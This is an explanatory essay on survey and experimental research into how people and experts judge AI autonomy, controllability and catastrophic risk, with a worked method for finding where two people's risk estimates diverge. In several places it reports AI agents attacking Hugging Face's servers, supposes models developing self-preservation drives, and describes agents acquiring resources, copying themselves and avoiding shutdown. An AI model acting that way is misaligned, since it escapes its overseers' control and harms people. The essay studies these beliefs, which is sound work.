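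A belief can be common even when few respondents mention it. If 60% of the 342 believed that AI needs a body, but only one in a hundred of those believers thought to write it down, the researchers would have counted two people, just as they would have if hardly anyone believed it.

Rethink Priorities warns that people's stated reasons may be justifications they thought of afterwards, and that some people would still disagree if they gave those reasons up. It didn't weight the sample to match the American population. It also didn't formally analyse comments from people who agreed with the statement, so the results don't show whether sceptics are more likely than others to think that AI will stay under control.

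Surveys usually find far more support for a belief when they state it and ask people whether they share it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports several nationally representative surveys of American adults. In one from mid-2023, with 1,099 participants, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, and 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 5% of people must have agreed with both. Some may have answered carelessly, but the two answers are compatible, because a person can think that humans will be able to control AI and also expect them not to do it.

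### Polls since the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents gave pollsters a reason to ask about AI systems that act by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Even more Americans worry that people will use the models to do harm.

Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between these two worries, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. People who worried a great deal about both still had to choose one, so more than a third of Americans may worry about autonomous agents. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

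The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. People could say this because they fear losing control, or because they think control is easy and expect the government to keep it.

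There isn't enough evidence to say whether the summer's events changed opinion about autonomy. The Quinnipiac University Poll gives no earlier figure for its question about agents and people. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the Hugging Face attack. But people could become much more worried about rogue agents without changing their minds about whether AI will make daily life worse. The 73% who were concerned in 2026 also can't be compared with the 47.9% who thought extinction likely in 2023, because being concerned about something is different from thinking it likely.

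All these polls measure worry or priorities, not whether respondents think an AI system could do serious harm without a person directing it. A respondent who thinks such harm is possible but very unlikely may therefore give the same answer as one who thinks it is impossible.

### Tools and agents

AI specialists might be expected to have more settled views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five matter most here:

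| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
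| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls the view of AI as a "controllable tool", people who expected AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. In the second, "uncontrollable agent", people who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

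Field describes the beliefs within each cluster as strongly correlated, but the diagram of the clusters links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation of 1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicts the other, and 0 that it doesn't help at all. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). Many experts may therefore hold one of two linked beliefs but not the other.

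The shares in the table also show that some people hold beliefs from both clusters. The tool cluster includes the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which 43% agreed with, and the agent cluster includes the belief that researchers should be concerned about them, which 77% agreed with. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both. Their position is reasonable, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

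Safety researchers differed from the other groups much more about whether we can always turn AIs off than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. On average, they rated the claim that such drives will emerge less than 0.4 points higher than academics and industry did, and the claim that we can always turn AIs off at least 1.4 points lower. If this pattern is real, specialists disagree less about whether AI systems will come to protect themselves than about whether people could stop them (premise 3 of the sceptical argument).

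But very few safety researchers took part. Each of their nine average scores matches a multiple of one-seventh after rounding, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they may have been more alike than safety researchers in general. Field points out that people interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to reply, which could have skewed the sample.

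### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Field's survey asked experts how well they knew terms from that research, including Bostrom's "instrumental convergence".

The paper is inconsistent about how many experts had heard of the term. The abstract says only 21% had, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had "only heard of it", which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the true figure must be higher because some of the 63% had heard it without knowing what it meant. Experts were less familiar with the idea than one might expect, but more familiar than the abstract implies.

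Among those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. If 21% of the 111 experts were in the first group, it had about 23 members, so the difference is about three people. The gap was larger between those who were familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and those who were not. Of those familiar with the term, 15% thought that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others, a difference of about seven people.

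Experts can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge. Those who didn't know the term may have worked out the idea themselves or seen it in a film.

### An assistant that turns itself on

An experiment can test whether changing one belief changes another that a survey has linked to it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 American adults in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

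In the first experiment, some participants read that Corion can't turn itself on and doesn't act independently. The others read that it can turn itself on at any time. In an example they were given, a breeze cooled the room, and Corion switched itself on, gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The second group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the first group.

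All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations. The group that read about the autonomous Corion scored about half a point higher, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (*d* = 0.28). A randomly chosen person from that group would rate AI as more harmful than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

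The second experiment described Corion as either sentient or not sentient, and the third and fourth varied both qualities at once. Pauketat and colleagues report the later results in a different form, so the table gives approximate conversions to *d*.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not tested |
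| 2 | 256 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | About 0.24 | None found |
| 4 | 1,451 | About 0.11 | None found |

The effect of autonomy on fear appeared in all three experiments that tested it, but it was smallest in the largest one, where it was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.043). The average effect across the three, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.16. The paper also reports pooled effects of 0.72 for autonomy and 0.92 for sentience, but these combine seven outcomes, including how autonomous and how sentient people thought Corion was. Quoting 0.72 as the effect of autonomy on fear therefore overstates it several times over.

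The results for sentience suggest that consciousness alone doesn't frighten people. In the second experiment, participants who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as far more autonomous, although they had not been told that it was. Pauketat and colleagues think this may explain why these participants found AI more threatening. When participants in the later experiments were told separately whether Corion was autonomous, its having feelings no longer made a detectable difference to perceived harm.

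The autonomous version of Corion both worked without supervision and changed its own goals, so the experiments can't show whether people react to a lack of human approval or to a system with aims of its own. An assistant that books flights all night without asking anyone would have been a better test of how people react to a lack of approval. The experiments also didn't vary what Corion had access to, which a sceptic who thinks that danger depends on passwords and money would want tested first. The questions about harm concerned AI in general. Participants may have decided that Corion was dangerous without changing their minds about any other system, or the story may have reminded them of what they already feared.

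Describing Corion as autonomous didn't increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. Perceived harm and support for bans were correlated, at between 0.45 and 0.58, but the description had only a small effect on perceived harm. In the fourth experiment, even if support for bans had risen in proportion to the correlation, it would have gone up by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.58), too little to detect reliably with 1,451 people. The questions also fit the story poorly. One asked about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant. The experiments therefore don't rule out the possibility that fear of autonomous AI affects what people want governments to do.

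### How much agency people see in AI

Corion was imaginary, but Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) studied views of real systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, they asked 975 American adults to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. One scale measured agency, defined as the ability to plan, work towards goals and exercise self-control. Adults scored 94 out of 100, while the AI systems scored between 22 and 39, all below an ant. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable as a rock of feeling pleasure or pain.

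Participants attributed the most agency to Cicero and AlphaZero, two systems that play board games. Neither can do anything outside a game, so participants weren't judging how much a system can affect the world. A Tesla with self-driving software scored highest among the systems on whether it would be wrong for it to harm someone and whether it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. It scored about the same as a chimpanzee, even though the description said that a human supervises it. Perhaps participants were thinking of the harm a car can do to a pedestrian.

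In their mid-2023 survey, Anthis and colleagues asked specifically about language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave them an average of 44 for seeking power, 43 for having their own motivations and 42 for deciding their own goals. Averages near the middle could mean that most people were unsure, or that confident believers and sceptics balanced each other out. The answers also date from before most people had heard of AI agents.

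### Whom people hold responsible

Much of the argument over whether agents "went rogue" in 2026 was about who had caused the damage. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people in Britain and the United States make that judgement. In their stories, an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. One experiment, with about 160 participants, compared three versions:

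| Who decided what | How far the AI caused the loss (0–100) | How far the human caused it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 62 | 82 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 |
| The AI decided to seek power, and chose hacking to pay for it | 78 | 48 |

In all three versions, the AI does the hacking. Participants held it more responsible when it had chosen the method itself, but whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. People who fear extinction worry about the power-seeking machine, yet participants judged it no more of a cause than a machine trying to carry out an ordinary request. If people apply the same intuition to the Hugging Face attack, they will probably hold the agents largely responsible, although OpenAI set the original task.

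People still blame humans when a machine makes its own choices. When Carro and Lagnado added the company that built the AI to the story, participants rated the company as a major cause, whether it had ignored its own safety tests or failed to run them. Adding the company lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI.

People also judge humans more harshly than machines in the same role. In another experiment, an AI told a human to make money, and the human chose to hack banks. Participants gave the human 92 and the AI 25, whereas a human who had given an AI the same instruction got 51. Carro and Lagnado think this may be because people expect a human to be able to refuse. If so, many people see AI systems as partly under someone else's control, even when they choose to commit a crime.

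The stories described a theft, and the questions were about who caused it. Someone could hold an AI fully responsible for emptying a bank account and still think it could never cut off a country's power. So these results help explain how people use the phrase "on its own", but they don't show how dangerous people think AI is.

### Which belief comes first

The simplest explanation for the correlations is that people fear AI because they think it acts independently. The Corion experiments are the best evidence for this because the researchers decided at random who read about an autonomous assistant. But they found only a small effect and measured it minutes after participants had read a short story. Years of believing that AI is autonomous might have a larger effect, or people might forget the story by the next day.

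Fear of AI could also come before beliefs about its autonomy and intent. Someone already uneasy about AI may be quicker to see intentions in what it does, while someone looking forward to it may find reasons to think it controllable. In Field's survey, experts who wanted to build AI better at science than the best human scientists "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, while those who never wanted to build it gave 1.8. Either view could have produced the other. To test whether fear comes first, researchers could have half of a group read an account of a disaster involving AI that leaves out how independently the system acted, then ask everyone how autonomous they think AI is.

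Or something else, such as familiarity with writing about AI safety, may lead people both to expect AI to protect itself and to worry about the risk. Suppose half of a group of 100 experts have read a lot of this writing. Of the readers, 80% expect AI to protect itself and 80% are worried. Of the others, 20% expect this and 20% are worried. Within each half, experts who expect self-preservation are no more likely to be worried than those who don't. A survey of the whole group would still find that 68% of those who expect self-preservation are worried, compared with 32% of those who don't, even though neither belief influenced the other.

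Field favours an explanation based on familiarity, but the survey included a small experiment that gives it little support. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions changed only slightly, and the differences between the texts weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Reading one short text also doesn't make someone familiar with a subject. Still, worry could easily lead to familiarity instead, since people who find the warnings convincing have more reason to keep reading about them.

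Political loyalty may also influence both opinions about the risk and views of AI's autonomy and intent. The Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. People may pick up opinions about AI, including whether it can be controlled, from the politicians and commentators they trust.

People can also become more afraid of AI without seeing more intention in it. Anthis and colleagues asked the same questions in late 2021 and again in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The share who thought AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%, and the share who thought it may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. Belief that the average AI has intentions didn't change significantly. People may have become more worried about job losses or misuse, neither of which requires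 a machine to have intentions.

Some of the correlation among experts may come from consistent reasoning. If an AI system has no goals, nothing in it would resist being switched off, so experts who believe AI systems lack goals have a reason to believe they wouldn't resist. An expert who changed their mind about goals would then probably change their mind about resistance too. Researchers could check this by questioning the same experts before and after an event like the Hugging Face attack and seeing which belief changed first.

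## Finding the point where two people part

Two people can agree on every fact about the incidents of 2026 and still disagree about whether an AI system could cause serious harm on its own. Field's tool and agent clusters show which beliefs tend to go together, but two particular people may differ over something else. To find where they differ most, they can break the claim into steps, each give every step a probability, and see which step has the largest gap.

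### Fixing the system, the outcome and the date

Both people need to be discussing the same claim before either estimates its probability. In "AI could cause a catastrophe", "AI" might mean an agent on sale today or a machine nobody has built, and "catastrophe" might mean a long blackout or the end of humanity.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much this matters. The researchers recruited 22 people for their opposing views on AI risk. Half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The other half were specialists worried about AI. The table shows each group's median estimate for four claims, with the ratio between them.

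| Claim | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| At least one of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

An "existential catastrophe" here means extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The "very bad outcomes" also include a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. Some of these outcomes involve misuse.

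The two groups nearly agreed about the risk of very bad outcomes when the deadline was 3023 instead of 2100. The sceptics mostly thought that AI would become dangerous much later than the concerned group did. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. If a sceptic and a concerned participant had argued about whether AI is dangerous without naming a date, they might not have realised that they nearly agreed.

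### An invented example

Maya and Tom are invented, and so are their figures. They start arguing when Tom says that a computer program can't hurt anyone because it has no hands. They agree to ask whether, by the end of 2035, one of the most capable AI agents that companies are running will have caused at least 10,000 deaths that no human intended. They write the claim as four steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

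| Step | Maya | Tom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent could get people or machines to do the physical work | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| If so, it could also get the money, computers and access it needs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| If so, defences would fail to stop it in time | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| If so, it would pursue a harmful course without being asked | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| All four steps | 2.9% | 0.006% | 480 |

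Maya and Tom each multiply their four figures to get the bottom row. Maya's estimate is 480 times Tom's, which is also the product of the ratios for the four steps (about 1.8 × 2.7 × 10 × 10). They should look first at defences and intent, where the ratios are largest.

Maya and Tom began by arguing about hands, but most of their disagreement is about defences and intent. If Maya completely persuaded Tom about hands and resources, he would adopt her figures of 0.9 and 0.8, but his estimate would rise only to 0.03%, and hers would still be 100 times higher. If she persuaded him about defences and intent instead, his estimate would rise to 0.6%, and hers would be less than five times higher.

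Because the steps multiply, their disagreement over defences affects the final estimate more than their disagreement over resources. Going from 0.02 to 0.2 for defences makes the estimate ten times larger, while going from 0.3 to 0.8 for resources makes it less than three times larger. Subtracting the figures would have misled them, since the largest difference is over resources (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5) and the difference over defences is only 0.18.

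Small probabilities are hard to judge, and Tom might well have said 0.05 instead of 0.02. With 0.05 for both defences and intent, his total would be 0.04%, and the ratio would fall from 480 to 77. Those two steps would still have the largest ratios, at 4 each, so the ranking of the steps is more trustworthy than the totals. The method fails if someone gives a step a probability of zero, because the ratio can't be calculated. Economics from the Top Down, for example, puts existential risk at "precisely zero". Anyone who gives a step zero should be asked whether they mean impossible or just very unlikely.

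Once Maya and Tom have found the step they disagree on, each should say what would change their figure. If that step is defences, Tom might name a test like Zero Energy with a live security team trying to stop the agent. If neither can think of anything, they have found out why they keep repeating the same argument.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The method depends on estimating each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, which people easily forget to do. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will become so capable that each of the four steps has a 90% chance of happening, and that otherwise each step has only a 10% chance. Any one step by itself then has a 26% chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). Multiplying four of those gives about 0.5%, but the person's own beliefs imply about 13%. If the first step happens, AI has probably become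 very capable, so the later steps become much more likely. The correct figures for the four steps are 26%, 65%, 86% and 90%.

This can also make a disagreement show up at the wrong step. If another person shared all these beliefs but put the chance of very capable AI at 2% instead of 20%, their final estimates would differ about tenfold. Most of that difference would appear in whichever two steps they wrote down first. Maya and Tom could guard against this by making "AI becomes very capable by 2035" a separate first step.

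A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. In the example of electricity companies that all rely on one faulty program to forecast demand, thousands of people could die without the program hiring anyone, stealing anything or pursuing a harmful course. If Maya and Tom both put the chance of 10,000 deaths by such a route at 0.5%, their totals become about 3.4% and 0.5%, and the ratio between them falls from 480 to about 7. Tom would therefore be wrong to quote 0.006%, his estimate for a single route, as his estimate of the danger from AI.

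Breaking an estimate into more steps can lower it without adding any information. Maya gives defences a 20% chance of failing. If Tom asks her to split this into five parts, such as nobody noticing the agent and nobody daring to switch it off, she may feel that 50% is a cautious answer for each. Multiplied together, these give about 3%. To get back to 20%, she would have to average about 72% per part, which may feel overconfident even though her original estimate implies it. Asking for the whole as well as the parts lets her notice a mismatch and revise one or the other.

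The same habit can push an estimate up. One participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to list what must go right for it to survive. Each group multiplied the probabilities on its list and concluded that its outcome was unlikely. If five safeguards each have a 90% chance of working, someone who thinks they must all work gets a 41% chance of disaster, while someone who thinks all five must fail gets 0.001%. So before two people compare numbers, they should settle whether one failure is enough to cause disaster.

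### Causes, forecasts and facts

The ratios show which step two people disagree about, but not why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where many AI researchers and company founders have appeared. They covered nearly all of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, extracted the conclusions, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. For existential risk, the models then paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different guest and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They labelled a disagreement a root if it would remain after the pair's other disagreements were settled.

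| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgements | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the rest. The "expected" column shows how common each type of premise was in the arguments. If people were equally likely to disagree about any type of premise, the two columns would match.

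About two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about what causes what or what will happen. Koçak and colleagues say that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts", which is too strong for existential risk, where nearly a fifth of the root disagreements were about facts. The gap between 19.0% and 38.6% is less surprising given that speakers mention many facts nobody would dispute. One guest, for example, used the premise that perpetual motion machines are impossible.

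That guest was the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose argument Koçak and colleagues compare with Yann LeCun's. The two appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven disagreements and traced them to three roots:

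- A forecast: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the other disagreements depend on this one.
- A causal claim: whether well-behaved AI systems could counter rogue ones, so that people could recover from a failure.
- A factual claim: whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

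Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, so their values were not at issue. All three roots of the disagreement concern whether people could stop a dangerous system or recover from it, which is the sceptic's third premise. But the last two roots overlap so much that a human reader might have counted them as one, and the third root is hardly a question of current fact. The two conclusions may not contradict each other, since a person can believe that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and also that the danger is manageable, as most people do about aeroplanes.

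The list leaves out hands, although LeCun brought them up. He argued that making a biological weapon takes practical expertise that a language model can't provide. Yampolskiy didn't address this in his argument, so the models had nothing to compare it with, and we can't tell whether the two men agree about it. Maya and Tom's method avoids this problem because both people have to give a number for every step.

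The guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts or the public, and they may not give their real reasons in an interview. For 76% of the conclusions across all topics, the models had to add at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with summaries that the models had written, so they couldn't have noticed anything the summaries left out. They also didn't check how the models sorted disagreements into types, which the percentages depend on.

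The Forecasting Research Institute's study, also published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), gives some support to the general result. Koçak and colleagues point out that the study let people question each other for weeks, which gave unstated values every chance to surface, and that it also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

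### Questions that might bring people closer

That study took place in April and May 2023. The participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics may have had little to do with that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously.

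Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The organisers had also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky. So Field's suggestion that sceptics don't know the arguments can't explain why these sceptics disagreed.

Some sceptics argued that AI couldn't cause extinction without big advances in robotics, and some of the concerned group replied that it could bribe or blackmail people, or act through computers alone. But this dispute was at most part of one of the main sources of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues listed, which was how hard it would be to kill everyone. The others were how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond.

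The participants also looked for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could, "in the wild", plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question would have narrowed the gap more than any other.

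Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement for a typical pair. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, and a no would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%. Most people in both groups expected a no, so most of the narrowing would come from concerned participants becoming slightly less worried. A yes would push some pairs further apart. For example, one concerned participant would go from 23% to about 31%, while her paired sceptic would stay at about 0.2%.

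Some questions that sound important had little effect on the estimates. For example, four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing instrumental goals would have left both groups' medians unchanged. That may be partly because of the wording, since one participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce. Another question, whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk, would probably have widened the gap. If they did, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, but the typical sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. So two people may also need to ask whose judgement each of them trusts.

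Participants considered each question separately, so the study can't show how much several surprising answers together would have changed their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that people may not update as they predict. Participants in the concerned group mostly didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, but some lowered their estimates during the project because of policy.

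The evidence on self-replication has changed since 2023. The steep rise in scores on AISI's component tests makes the sceptics' estimate of 1% by 2030 look too low, but passing tests of separate steps doesn't show that a model can do the whole task. The attack on Hugging Face's servers is relevant to acquiring resources, but breaking into a server is different from copying a model's weights or keeping a copy running while people try to shut it down.

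Whether a future result counts as a yes may depend on how the criteria are read. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study couldn't tell whether a model would have to break into secured private computing clusters to qualify. The reader thought this would be much harder than meeting the other criteria, and that among humans it would take a team of engineers. The Zero Energy results make the version that requires a break-in look less unlikely than it did in 2024, although nobody was defending that network. Two people using this question to settle an argument should agree in advance which version they mean.
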